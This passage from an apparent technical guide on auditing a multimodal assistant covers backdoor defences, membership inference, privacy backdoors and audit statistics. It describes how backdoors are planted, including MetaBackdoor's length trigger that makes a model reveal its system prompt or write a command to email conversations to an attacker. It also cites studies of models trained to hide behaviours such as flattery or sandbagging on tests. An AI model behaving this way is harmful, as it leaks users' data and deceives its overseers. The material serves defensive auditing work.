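
FlowGuard might miss a backdoor that adds a phrase to the end of a normal answer, because the first word stays the same. It can check more words, but checking three takes three times as long. The company could plant harmless test backdoors of each type in copies of its assistant and see which ones FlowGuard detects.

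### CleanCLIP and later repairs

Filtering leaves the backdoor in the model, so a company that has the weights may prefer to remove it. Bansal and colleagues published CleanCLIP in 2023, one of the first repairs designed for a model with a shared embedding space. It continues training a suspect CLIP model on trusted pairs with the loss

$$L=\lambda_1 L_{\text{pair}}+\lambda_2\,(L_{\text{image}}+L_{\text{text}})$$

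$L_{\text{pair}}$ is CLIP's usual contrastive loss. $L_{\text{image}}$ pulls together the embeddings of two altered versions of the same image, such as a cropped version and a recoloured one, and $L_{\text{text}}$ does the same for captions.

The usual loss alone does little to make the model forget a trigger, because triggers never appear in trusted pairs. The extra terms make each encoder learn what two versions of the same input have in common, independently of the other modality. This reorganises the embedding space and can weaken the link between a trigger and the attacker's caption. Huang and colleagues group CleanCLIP with methods that depend on heavy data augmentation, which uses many altered copies of the data. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang and colleagues cite two successors from 2024, CleanerCLIP and a method that unlearns the backdoor from local tokens.

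These methods repair only the encoder, so they can't remove a backdoor from a connector or language model that another supplier added later. If the company repairs an encoder, it also has to retest the rest of the system, because the connector was trained on the encoder's old features.

RVPT, the 2025 defence tested against BadCLIP, also adjusts a CLIP model using clean samples. In the connector study, fine-tuning did little to stop the image attack, while heavy pruning stopped most of it but made captions somewhat worse. Zhang and colleagues say that most existing defences for vision-language models tuned on poisoned data fine-tune on clean samples or retrain on filtered data, as BYE does. They argue that such retraining is expensive and often makes the model worse at its task.

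### Moving defences from one modality to another

Many repairs were developed for image classifiers. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defences on images, text and audio. Each test used a model that handled only one modality, despite the word "multimodal" in the benchmark's full title, so the results don't cover fusion or joint triggers.

The table shows one attack from each modality, with 10% of the data poisoned. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

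| Repair | Image (ResNet18, patch) | Audio (small CNN, blended sound) | Text (BERT, inserted text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1%, 94.9% | 89.6%, 95.6% | 85.8%, 99.8% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 78.4%, 3.5% | 91.0%, 0.3% | 79.6%, 17.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 70.2%, 2.4% | 71.9%, 1.3% | 50.9%, 0.0% |
| CLP | 39.6%, 13.4% | 89.6%, 95.6% | – |
| ABL | 54.1%, 0.0% | 81.1%, 93.5% | 49.0%, 100% |

Plain fine-tuning transferred best. The remaining 17.8% on text may be ordinary error rather than a backdoor, because the task had only two classes, positive and negative, and a model that is right about 80% of the time will put roughly a fifth of the test inputs into the wrong class anyway.

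Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the model. Its ASR of 0.0% on text is misleading because accuracy was 50.9%, about what a model would get by giving the same answer to every input. Three of the four text attacks had the same accuracy after fine-pruning but an ASR of 100%. The models were apparently ignoring the text and repeating one answer, so the ASR depended only on which answer that was.

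CLP removes parts of the network that react too strongly to small changes, and it finds them through batch normalisation layers. It couldn't run on BERT, which has no such layers. Most language models and vision transformers also lack them, so CLP would need a redesign to work on a typical vision-language model. On audio, it seems to have changed almost nothing.

ABL tries to identify poisoned samples early in training and then makes the model unlearn them. Yu and colleagues say it performs exceptionally well on images, although it lowered accuracy on clean images from 77.1% to 54.1%. It failed against most audio and text attacks.

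A low ASR also doesn't prove that a repair restored normal behaviour. After fine-tuning, one audio attack produced the attacker's class only 1.6% of the time, but the model classified just 16.9% of the triggered recordings correctly. The trigger may have distorted the sound too much for any model to classify. The auditor should run the same triggered inputs through a clean model and compare the two models' accuracy.

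The benchmark's two detectors gave many false alarms. STRIP mixes an input with other inputs and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. On the text attack in the table, it caught 98.8% of poisoned samples, but about four out of five samples it flagged were clean. Activation clustering flagged clean and poisoned samples at almost the same rate in all three modalities, so it was about as useful as picking samples at random. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe its results as promising.

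They also found that detection accuracy rose from 62.8% to 68.2% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Accuracy is a poor measure here because, with 10% of the samples poisoned, a detector that flagged nothing would score 90%.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they moved image filters to vision-language models. Altering the pixels weakened a backdoor in CLIP but hardly affected one in LLaVA. One defence, which flips, shrinks and rotates the picture, left the hidden-message attack working 100% of the time on VQAv2 and reduced clean accuracy from 65.5% to 9.4%. In a similar case on another dataset, the model often gave the attacker's answer to clean pictures. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since they could use only part of one filter, BDMAE, but the other filters did poorly too.

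### Which stages the defences cover

The company should start with its 200,000 scraped items, because it has the data and can remove anything suspicious before tuning. It could run a mismatch test with an independently trained model, then check the pictures and recordings separately for outliers, although nobody has tested the outlier method on sound. CleanSight could then be a second defense for pictures, but typed questions would still have no tested filter.

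The table shows where researchers have tested each defence against planted backdoors. A dash means that the studies discussed here include no such test, though the defence might still work. For late fusion, the evidence comes from single-modality models like those used as its branches.

| Defence | Encoder | Connector | Early fusion | Intermediate fusion | Late fusion | Joint trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
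| Outlier screening (Huang and colleagues) | Image triggers | – | – | – | – | – |
| BYE (Rong and colleagues) | – | – | – | Image triggers | – | – |
| CleanSight (Zhang and colleagues) | – | Image triggers | – | Image triggers | – | – |
| FlowGuard (Yeon and colleagues) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Odd-one-out network | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| CleanCLIP and RVPT | Image triggers | – | – | – | – | – |
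| Fine-tuning or pruning the connector | – | Image-planted backdoor | – | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning one branch (Yu and colleagues) | – | – | – | – | Image, audio or text triggers | – |

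## Testing what the combined inputs reveal about private data

Training data often contains personal information, such as a face in a photograph, a voice in a recording or a diagnosis in a report. A model trained on such data can reveal some of this information even without tampering, and attackers design some backdoors to make it reveal more.

Leakage can begin when someone pairs the raw data. A photograph with no name attached can be linked to a post that has one if both share a time and place. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) cites research on social media in which an attacker who combined images, text, locations and hashtags inferred people's relationships more accurately than with one modality.

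Encoded features can reveal traits that the task doesn't need. In *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition* (2019), models trained only to recognise emotions also learned features that revealed the speaker's gender. Protecting one modality may not be enough. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (2026), a survey, warns that an attacker with leaked video could learn to reconstruct people's appearance from skeleton data, which records only joint positions.

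The finished model's output can reveal that a record was in the training set, or part of what the record contained.

### Membership inference and how to measure it

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a model was trained on a particular record. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard test as a game. The model's owner trains it on a random part of a larger dataset, then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from inside or outside that part. The attacker sees the record, queries the model and guesses whether it was trained on that record. Models usually have a lower loss on records they were trained on, so the attacker can do better than chance.

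Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on scans of patients with a certain tumour, anyone who learns that a person's scan was in the set also learns that person's diagnosis.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. Suppose two attacks each examine 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy | Flags that are correct |
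|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 210 | 10 | 60% | 95% |

Attack A is only slightly better than guessing about any given person, while attack B identifies 210 people almost with certainty. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack finds) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). At a false-positive rate of 1%, attack B finds 21% of members, while guessing would find 1%.

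### Early attacks on captioning models and CLIP

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe *M^4I* as the first work on membership inference against multimodal models. They trained image-captioning models on 3,000 image-caption pairs and tried to distinguish those pairs from 3,000 others in the same dataset. From the model, the attacker saw only the generated caption. One attack measured how closely that caption matched the real one, and the other compared its features with those of the image.

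The attacker trained a shadow model, a stand-in whose training data it knew, to learn how to recognise members. When the attacker also knew the target's design and the kind of data used, the two attacks were right 72.5% and 94.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. These average accuracies don't show how many members an attacker could identify with confidence. A training set of 3,000 pairs is also small enough for a model to memorise much of it.

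Training shadow models to imitate CLIP is too expensive for most attackers. In *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023) instead used the fact that contrastive training makes each image similar to its own caption. Their simplest attack flagged an image-caption pair as training data if its cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. On a CLIP model trained on LAION, a collection of 400 million web images with captions, it identified 7.2% of the training pairs at a 1% false-positive rate.

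Their strongest attack started with pairs known to be non-members, such as ones published after the model. It marked other pairs with unusually high similarity as probable members, then trained a classifier to separate the two groups by their features. This found 72.1% of members. But the non-members came from other datasets, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise LAION data.

### High scores without querying the model

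*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that attacks that never query the model separate members from non-members better than published attacks do. They succeed because the two groups come from different sources or periods.

In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) found the same flaw in VL-MIA, a benchmark for vision-language models. In one half of the benchmark, the non-member photographs came from a later period than the member photographs. A simple classifier given only the images reached an AUC of 0.949, higher than the 0.82 reported for the best attack on the models.

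Miyamoto and colleagues then trained a LLaVA-type model entirely on public data, so they knew which images it had seen. For each of its three training stages, they matched 1,000 members with 1,000 similar non-members. Ten attacks had AUCs between 0.407 and 0.527, and none found more than 7.8% of members at a 5% false-positive rate.

They describe this as no better than guessing, but with 2,000 images, 0.407 is too far below 0.5 to be due to chance. An attacker who reversed the guesses would score 0.593. The 0.407 score comes from the connector's training stage, where the image-only classifier also scored 0.583, so members and non-members probably still differed slightly. The instruction-tuning stage is the cleanest test because its members and non-members came from the same dataset. The attacks scored 0.484 to 0.527 at that stage.

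### Strong leakage from robot models

Vision-language-action models, which control robots, leaked much more. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on half of the demonstrations in each of four sets of simulated tasks and kept the other half as non-members. Their attack gave the model the picture and instruction from one moment of a demonstration and measured how close its action was to the demonstrated one. On OpenVLA, the attack identified 70% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

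Differences between the two halves can't easily explain this. On the set where Peng and colleagues tracked training, the attack had an AUC of 0.505 before fine-tuning, 0.801 after 1,000 steps and about 0.92 at the end. Each model trained repeatedly on fewer than 230 demonstrations, whereas Miyamoto and colleagues' model had hundreds of thousands of examples at every stage. A company that tunes a model repeatedly on a small private dataset should expect results closer to the robot models'.

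Peng and colleagues also flagged whole demonstrations by how smooth the model's movements were. On OpenVLA, they report finding 97% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But they tested only 100 non-members, so that rate means they had no false alarms, and the true rate could be as high as 3%. The same attack did only slightly better than chance on another model, π0-fast, with an average AUC of 0.61.

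### Whether a pair reveals more than one input

The evidence on whether image-text pairs reveal more than text alone is mixed. *Lost in Modality* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2025) tested attacks that infer whether an example was in a model's training data, using the DeepSeek-VL and InternVL model families. On data similar to the training data, attacks that used both image and text did slightly better than text-only attacks. On other data, adding the image hid the signs that an example had been used in training.

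In the robot study, the pairing of picture and instruction mattered more. One attack flagged records on which the model was unusually confident in its own action. With the original instruction, its average AUC on OpenVLA was 0.84. When Peng and colleagues kept the picture but asked only "What action should the robot take?", the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Many demonstrations of a task presumably share the same instruction, so the instruction alone probably didn't identify the record. More likely, a picture from the training data made the model unusually confident only when it came with the instruction it was paired with in training. The study didn't test the instruction without the picture.

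The emotion study found that combined features revealed gender better than features from sound or text alone, and that sound revealed more than text. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) found a similar effect across tasks rather than modalities, using models trained on the same data to predict age, gender and race. Combining the models' outputs for a record showed whether it was in the training data more reliably than any one model's output did.

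None of these studies measures both how much each modality matters to the task and how much it leaks, so they can't show whether the most important modality leaks most. The robot result gives reason to doubt that it does, because *FlowHijack* reports that such models rely mainly on vision, yet the picture alone revealed almost nothing on OpenVLA. An auditor should therefore measure leakage separately for each modality.

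### Memorised objects in CLIP

A model may also reveal what a training record contained. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) explains a test for this by Jayaraman and colleagues, called déjà vu memorisation:

1. Take the caption of a training image and find the public images that the model places closest to it.
2. Use the objects in those images to guess what was in the training image, including objects that the caption doesn't mention.
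3. Repeat this with a reference model that never saw the pair, and compare the two sets of guesses.

Suppose a caption mentions only a birthday party, but the photograph shows ten kinds of object. If an auditor can identify six of them using the tested model and four using the reference model, the gap of two is evidence of memorisation. The four identified with the reference model are things one would expect at most birthday parties.

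*Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that this test ignores layout and visual patterns, and that suitable public images may not exist. Its own measure, CLIPMem, works directly on the model's features. Jayaraman and colleagues reduced memorisation but made the model less useful, while *Captured by Captions* reports reducing it without that loss.

### A membership test for the company's assistant

The company can avoid the flaw in VL-MIA by planning the test before tuning. It should first remove duplicates, then hold back a random 2,000 of its 200,000 scraped items. After tuning, the auditor compares these with 2,000 random items that the contractor did use. At a 1% false-positive rate, 20 of the held-back items would be wrongly flagged, enough for a rough estimate.

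The auditor should run the same attack on a model that saw neither group, such as the assistant before tuning. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses such a "blind" model and counts as leakage only the accuracy above what the attack achieves on it. To compare modalities, the auditor can repeat the attack with the real picture and a neutral question, then with the real question and a neutral picture.

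### What features and gradients reveal during training

Split training lets two organisations train one model without exchanging raw data. For example, a hospital with X-rays and a clinic with written reports each run their own encoder and send only features to a shared fusion network, which sends gradients back to each encoder. The partners also have to match each X-ray with the right patient's report, a step called record linkage.

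Gradients can contain the raw input. In a layer that computes $z = Wx + b$, the gradients for one record are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,x^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}$$

so anyone who sees both can divide one by the other and recover $x$. If the input is $(3, 5)$ and one output's gradient is 0.2, the weight gradients are $(0.6, 1.0)$. Dividing by 0.2 gives $(3, 5)$ again. With a batch of records the gradients add up, so this simple division returns a mixture.

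For deeper networks, the attacker instead searches for the input by adjusting an invented one until it produces nearly the same gradients as the real one. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues cite work by Geiping and colleagues (2020) in which a server in federated training reconstructed users' images this way without breaking the protocol. A malicious server can reconstruct inputs more accurately by changing the model it sends out. In these attacks, each user trains a copy of the whole model, so the results don't show how much data leaks when partners hold different modalities.

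Late fusion can also reveal labels to a partner. If the shared network adds the partners' logits and uses the standard classification loss, each partner receives the gradient $p-y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If the predicted probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second class is correct, the gradient is $(0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$. Only the true class has a negative entry, so the hospital would learn a diagnosis that only the clinic was supposed to know.

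### Privacy backdoors

A privacy backdoor makes a customer's fine-tuning data easier to identify. It has no trigger in the usual sense, because it takes effect when the customer fine-tunes the model. Wen and colleagues planted one in CLIP as follows:

1. The attacker chooses records that the customer might use, and trains the model to have an unusually high loss on them. It also trains on ordinary data to keep the model useful.
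2. The customer downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private data, which may include some of those records.
3. Fine-tuning sharply lowers the loss on the records it includes, while the loss on the others stays high.
4. The attacker queries the finished model and flags the records with low loss.

The researchers chose 1,000 target records and fine-tuned on a random half of each dataset.

| Dataset | Members found at 1% false positives, clean model | Same, poisoned model | Accuracy after tuning, clean | Accuracy after tuning, poisoned |
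|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 18.8% | 50.3% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 16.4% | 84.4% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% | 96.2% | 95.7% |

The customer would hardly notice the loss of accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP as an image classifier, so each private record was a picture with a class label. The results don't show how much the attack would reveal about pictures paired with full captions or medical reports.

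Ordinary backdoors don't seem to have the same effect. *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) found that they influenced membership inference less than other data poisoning did.

Before tuning, the company could check for a privacy backdoor by measuring the loss on its private records in both the downloaded model and an independent one. A group of ordinary records with an unusually high loss in only the downloaded model would be suspicious. Very low losses would be too, because Wen and colleagues had to reverse the method for language models and make them memorise the target records first. Nobody has tested this check, and an attacker might find a subtler method. Comparing the file's hash with that of the official release is simpler and would expose an altered copy.

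### MetaBackdoor: disclosure triggered by length

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen (a different Wen), Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that disclose data when the input reaches a certain length. A language model receives information about the positions of its tokens as well as their content, because it needs to know their order. The model can learn to use the position information as a trigger, so the text itself can be completely ordinary. In classification tests, 90 poisoned samples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

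In one test, the model was trained to reveal its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) at 64 tokens. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and every time at 67, even with prompts it had never seen.

In another, the model wrote a command to email the conversation to the attacker. This happened in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and 75% of trials above 700, although only 32 trials were that long. A user could therefore activate the backdoor just by continuing to talk. The researchers call this a proof of concept because the software around the model would still have to carry out the command. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* suggests requiring a person to confirm such actions.

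Fine-tuning on an unrelated task reduced the backdoor's success rate at revealing the system prompt to about 40%. ONION, a filter that removes unusual words, left a classification backdoor working at least 90% of the time. Any failures occurred only because the filter shortened some inputs below the backdoor's length threshold. The researchers recommend testing inputs that have the same meaning but different lengths.

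*MetaBackdoor* tested only text inputs, although some of its models, such as Gemma-3-4B, also accept images. In a LLaVA-type model, a picture adds hundreds of tokens, so attaching any picture might push a short question past the length threshold. The auditor could then mistake a length trigger for an image trigger. To tell them apart, the auditor can replace the picture with harmless text of the same token length and see whether the disclosure continues.

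### Countermeasures and their costs

**Differential privacy** limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. During training, the developer caps the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $R$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in R]+\delta$$

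Differential privacy with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limits membership inference, because an attack's true-positive rate can't exceed $e^\varepsilon$ times its false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. If $\delta$ is negligible and the false-positive rate is 1%, an attacker can find at most 2.7% of members when $\varepsilon=1$ and 20% when $\varepsilon=3$. When $\varepsilon=5$, the formula gives no useful limit because the result is above 100%.

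Protecting privacy can greatly reduce accuracy. *Kinematics-Induced Multimodal 3D Human Pose Estimation with Subject-Level Privacy* (2026) combined cameras, LiDAR and radar to estimate people's body positions. At $\varepsilon=1$, an attacker could barely tell who had been in the training data, but the estimates became much less accurate.

An auditor should ask what counts as one record. That study protected each person, which is a much stronger guarantee than protecting each file. If someone appears in 50 files, a guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ per file could weaken to $\varepsilon=50$ for that person. Guarantees for separate modalities also add up, so two encoders trained on the same people with $\varepsilon=1$ each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of up to 2.

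For the same reason, differential privacy doesn't guarantee protection against backdoors. Ten poisoned records at $\varepsilon=1$ can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

**Deduplication** takes much less compute. A model is trained on a repeated record more often in each pass through the data, so it is more likely to memorise it. Exact hashes miss cropped or recompressed copies, while looser matching takes more compute and may remove useful examples. The developer should look for duplicates within each modality as well as duplicate pairs, because one photograph may appear with several captions.

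**Limiting exposed embeddings** means returning only what users need. Ko and colleagues' attack on CLIP wouldn't work on a product that returns only answers, because it required the features of both the image and the caption. But Hu and colleagues' attack needed only captions, and Peng and colleagues' attack needed only actions. Partial limits may also leave a lot exposed. When Wen, Marchyok and colleagues could see only a language model's five most likely next words, their privacy backdoor still identified 44.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 87.4% with full access.

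Adding noise to the answers can make the product useless. In the robot study, adding noise to the robot's actions or rounding them reduced the leak, but the robot often failed at its task. The best compromise was to switch off random parts of the network during use. This lowered the attack's AUC from about 0.92 to 0.72, while the robot's success rate fell from about 70% to 67%.

**Separating identifiers** makes records harder to link. A hospital can store X-rays under one set of random codes and reports under another, and have a third party keep the table that matches them. This adds work whenever someone needs the pairs for training, and it doesn't help if the contents identify the patient, as a face or a voice can.

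### Where privacy measures hinder a backdoor check

Many backdoor checks need the same information that privacy measures hide.

| Privacy measure | Check it hinders | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data stays with its owner | Screening for mismatched pairs and outliers | The owner runs the auditor's software and shares scores, plus a few flagged items |
| Different codes for each modality | Comparing a picture with its caption | A third party joins the pairs for the test and then deletes the joined copy |
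| Secure aggregation, which shows a federated coordinator only the sum of the updates | Inspecting one partner's update | Enforce a size limit on each update, and test the model after every round |
| Noise during training | Comparing weights with a clean model | Train several clean models with the same amount of noise |
| Answers only, without probabilities or attention | FlowGuard, CleanSight and trigger inversion | Give the auditor full access in a closed environment |
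| Deduplication | Noticing that a picture or caption recurs | Keep a protected copy of the original data |

The first solution depends on the data's owner, who may also be a suspect. A contractor that poisoned its own data could leave the poisoned items out of the screening. To make this harder, the auditor can require a hash of every training file before explaining how the screening works, then have an independent party repeat the tuning on exactly those files. If the repeated model differs from the delivered one by more than normal training variation, the contractor may have used other data.

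## Planning the audit and stating what it shows

A test plan lists, for each stage in the system map, a check, the person who runs it and the result that counts as a pass. The company and the auditor should agree on all of this before testing starts, because almost any result can pass if someone sets the pass mark afterwards.

### Ranking the stages

An auditor can decide where to start by scoring each stage from 1 to 3 on how easily an attacker could reach it, how much harm a backdoor there could do, and how weak the existing defences are. Multiplying the scores gives a rough order for the company's assistant:

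| Stage | Access | Harm | Weakness of defences | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped items | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Connector | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Adapter and tuning run | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Language model before tuning | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Encoder | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The encoder and connector score lower on harm because typed questions don't pass through them. If the assistant could also run commands or send messages, every stage would score 3 for harm. The scores are judgements, so a product of 12 doesn't mean twice the risk of a product of 6. The connector ties with the adapter but comes first in the plan because it is easy to replace.

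| Stage | Check | Owner | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped items | Record each file's source and hash, then screen for mismatched pairs and outliers | Company's data team | Every file has a source, and reviewers can explain any flagged group that shares a mark and a subject |
| Connector | Train a replacement on trusted data | Company's engineers | The replacement scores within two points of the supplied connector on normal tasks, and the company adopts it |
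| Adapter and tuning run | Repeat the tuning several times from the hashed files | Independent laboratory | The delivered adapter differs from the repeats no more than they differ from each other |
| Language model | Compare hashes and scan for text triggers | Auditor | The hash matches, and no candidate trigger works |
| Encoder | Compare hashes, and compare test triggers on an independent encoder | Auditor | The hash matches, and no trigger has more than twice the effect it has on the other encoder |
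| Finished assistant | Test every combination of triggers | Auditor | No suspicious output in 300 inputs per combination |

The two-point and twofold limits are starting values, and the auditor should adjust them after testing some clean systems. The contractor is not responsible for any of the checks because it is one of the possible attackers. The last check applies to every stage, so the auditor should run it even if time is short.

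Ranking by task weight alone would produce a worse plan. In the earlier invented example, the question had a task weight of 0.74 and the picture 0.26. An auditor who divided 100 hours by these weights would spend 74 on typed questions, which never reach the connector. Task weight also doesn't measure how easily an input can carry a backdoor, as Han and colleagues found with their speech recogniser. An attacker's access can matter more than either. Someone who can only put pictures on the web will use a picture, even if a word would work better.

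### Testing every combination of inputs

With $K$ modalities, $2^K-1$ combinations contain at least one trigger. The assistant takes a picture, a recording and a question, so it has seven: each input alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together. Testing each input alone would miss the other four combinations, and a joint backdoor may respond only to one of those.

Each combination needs two controls. The first is the same inputs with no changes, which shows how often the assistant gives the suspicious output anyway. The second is the same inputs with harmless changes of similar size in the same places, such as a grey square, a quiet hum or an ordinary extra word. If the grey square causes the same wrong answer as the suspected patch, the assistant may simply be sensitive to anything that covers part of the picture.

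With 300 inputs, one set of triggers requires 300 unaltered runs, 2,100 triggered runs and 2,100 runs with harmless changes, or 4,500 in total. Testing several triggers per modality adds combinations quickly. With $m$ candidates for each modality, the number is

$$(m+1)^K-1$$

because each input can carry any one of the $m$ triggers or none. Five candidates per input make 215 combinations and 64,500 triggered runs, which take just under two hours at ten answers a second. Twenty candidates make 9,260 combinations and would take more than three days.

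### What no activations in 300 trials means

Suppose a trigger activates a backdoor on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance of seeing no activation in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For $n=300$ the bound is 1.0%. If the trigger worked more often than that, the auditor would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing it work. With one activation in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

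The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test and to the trigger the auditor used, not to a different word or patch. The inputs also have to be independent. If the auditor makes 300 test pictures by cropping 30 photographs ten ways, the ten crops of a photograph may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

Testing seven combinations also gives seven chances for a bound to be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all seven bounds at once, the auditor can divide the 5% error allowance by seven, which raises each bound to about 1.6%. Lowering each bound back to 1% takes 492 inputs per combination.

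A 1% success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Someone who submits 100 different triggered pictures has a 63% chance of at least one success. The company should therefore base the number of audit trials on how often an attacker could try and how much damage one success would do.

### When a scanner raises an alarm

Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor, and a scanner flags 90% of those but also 10% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 with backdoors and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. So only 90 of the 1,080 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor.

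The answer depends heavily on how common backdoors are, and nobody knows the real figure:

| Share of models with a backdoor | Correct alarms | Backdoored models among those passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is not enough to accuse a supplier. A second scan helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first scan's. In that case, with the same error rates and 1% of models backdoored, about 45% of models flagged by both scanners would have a backdoor. But two scanners may flag the same natural trojan, a trigger-like weakness that nobody planted, and then the second alarm adds little evidence. Reproducing the behaviour with real inputs, and then finding the component that causes it, gives better evidence than another scan.

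### Calibrating the audit with hidden test backdoors

An auditor who finds no backdoor needs to know how often the same audit would detect one that was there. The company can measure this by asking someone outside the audit team to plant harmless backdoors in copies of the system and mix them with clean copies. That person should vary the stage, trigger and output of the backdoors, so that the auditors can't rely on looking for one strange word. They can also give the company a hash of the answer list before the audit, so that the company can check later that nobody changed the list.

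With four backdoors at each of four stages, the results might look like this:

| Stage of the planted backdoor | Found | 95% range for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped items | 4 of 4 | 40–100% |
| Encoder | 3 of 4 | 19–99% |
| Connector | 2 of 4 | 7–93% |
| Adapter | 1 of 4 | 1–81% |
| All stages | 10 of 16 | 35–85% |

Four copies per stage are too few to rank the stages with confidence, but they can reveal a check that isn't working. Suppose the auditors also flagged one of eight clean copies, and the company had put the chance of a backdoor at 1% before the audit. A clean result would then lower that chance to about 0.4%, assuming a real attacker would choose backdoors about as hard to find as the planted ones.

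The method of planting can matter a lot. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent then investigated each version and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

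That average combines two very different results. With the best tool, the agent succeeded about 85% of the time on versions trained on documents describing the behaviour, but the published figures imply only about 31% on versions trained on example conversations. An auditor who calibrated with only the first kind would have greatly overestimated how often the audit succeeds. Some tools also lowered the agent's success rate. One that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest cut the rate to 22.3%.

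These models handle only text, and many of the behaviours appear without a specific trigger, so the percentages don't carry over to the company's assistant. The test is also generous in allowing ten guesses per run, because a company might have to investigate nine false suspicions to find one real backdoor.

Small exercises have limits too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately do badly on tests, used ten models and one team of auditors. The paper acknowledges that this can't produce a reliable detection rate, and that methods that worked after the team knew the answers might have failed beforehand. The company should count only the backdoors its auditors report before anyone opens the answer list.

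The auditors also need the same access in the exercise as in the real audit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. Teams that could read samples of the training data found it, while the team without that access failed. If the company's auditors can read the scraped items but not the encoder's training data, they should state this in the report.

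A similar exercise can calibrate the privacy tests. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) plants made-up 16-character secrets in a model, trains it to refuse requests for them, and measures what a limited number of questions fails to reveal. A leak counts only if the whole secret appears in the first 256 tokens of an answer, directly or in a common encoding called base64. This rule is clear and repeatable but would miss an answer that reveals 15 of the 16 characters. The company's auditors should decide in advance whether partial leaks count.

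### Tests that give false reassurance

Auditors sometimes test a model before the customer adapts it, and so miss a backdoor that stays dormant until then. Test results for the adapted assistant can also go out of date, for example if the contractor replaces the adapter a month later.

If a company divides testing among image, sound and language teams, it may accidentally test each modality only on its own. All three teams could report a pass even though nobody had tested a picture and a question together. To avoid this, the plan makes the auditor responsible for all seven combinations of modalities.

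Published triggers are a useful start, but attackers can read the same papers and choose different triggers. The test set should also include triggers that suit the product, such as a shop logo, a ringtone or a phrase customers often type, and someone outside the audit team should choose some of them. A trigger search can find triggers that none of these people thought of, within the limits of the search method.

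After a repair stops the known trigger, related triggers may still work, so the auditor should rerun the whole audit plan. Reese and colleagues concluded from the TrojAI programme that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is completely clean.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers backdoors, but only in high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. The article also lists adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't prescribe a test, a success rate or a number of trials.

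The company's assistant might not be high-risk if it only answers general questions about photographs and sounds, but it probably would be if an employer used it to sort job applicants.

These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

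| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
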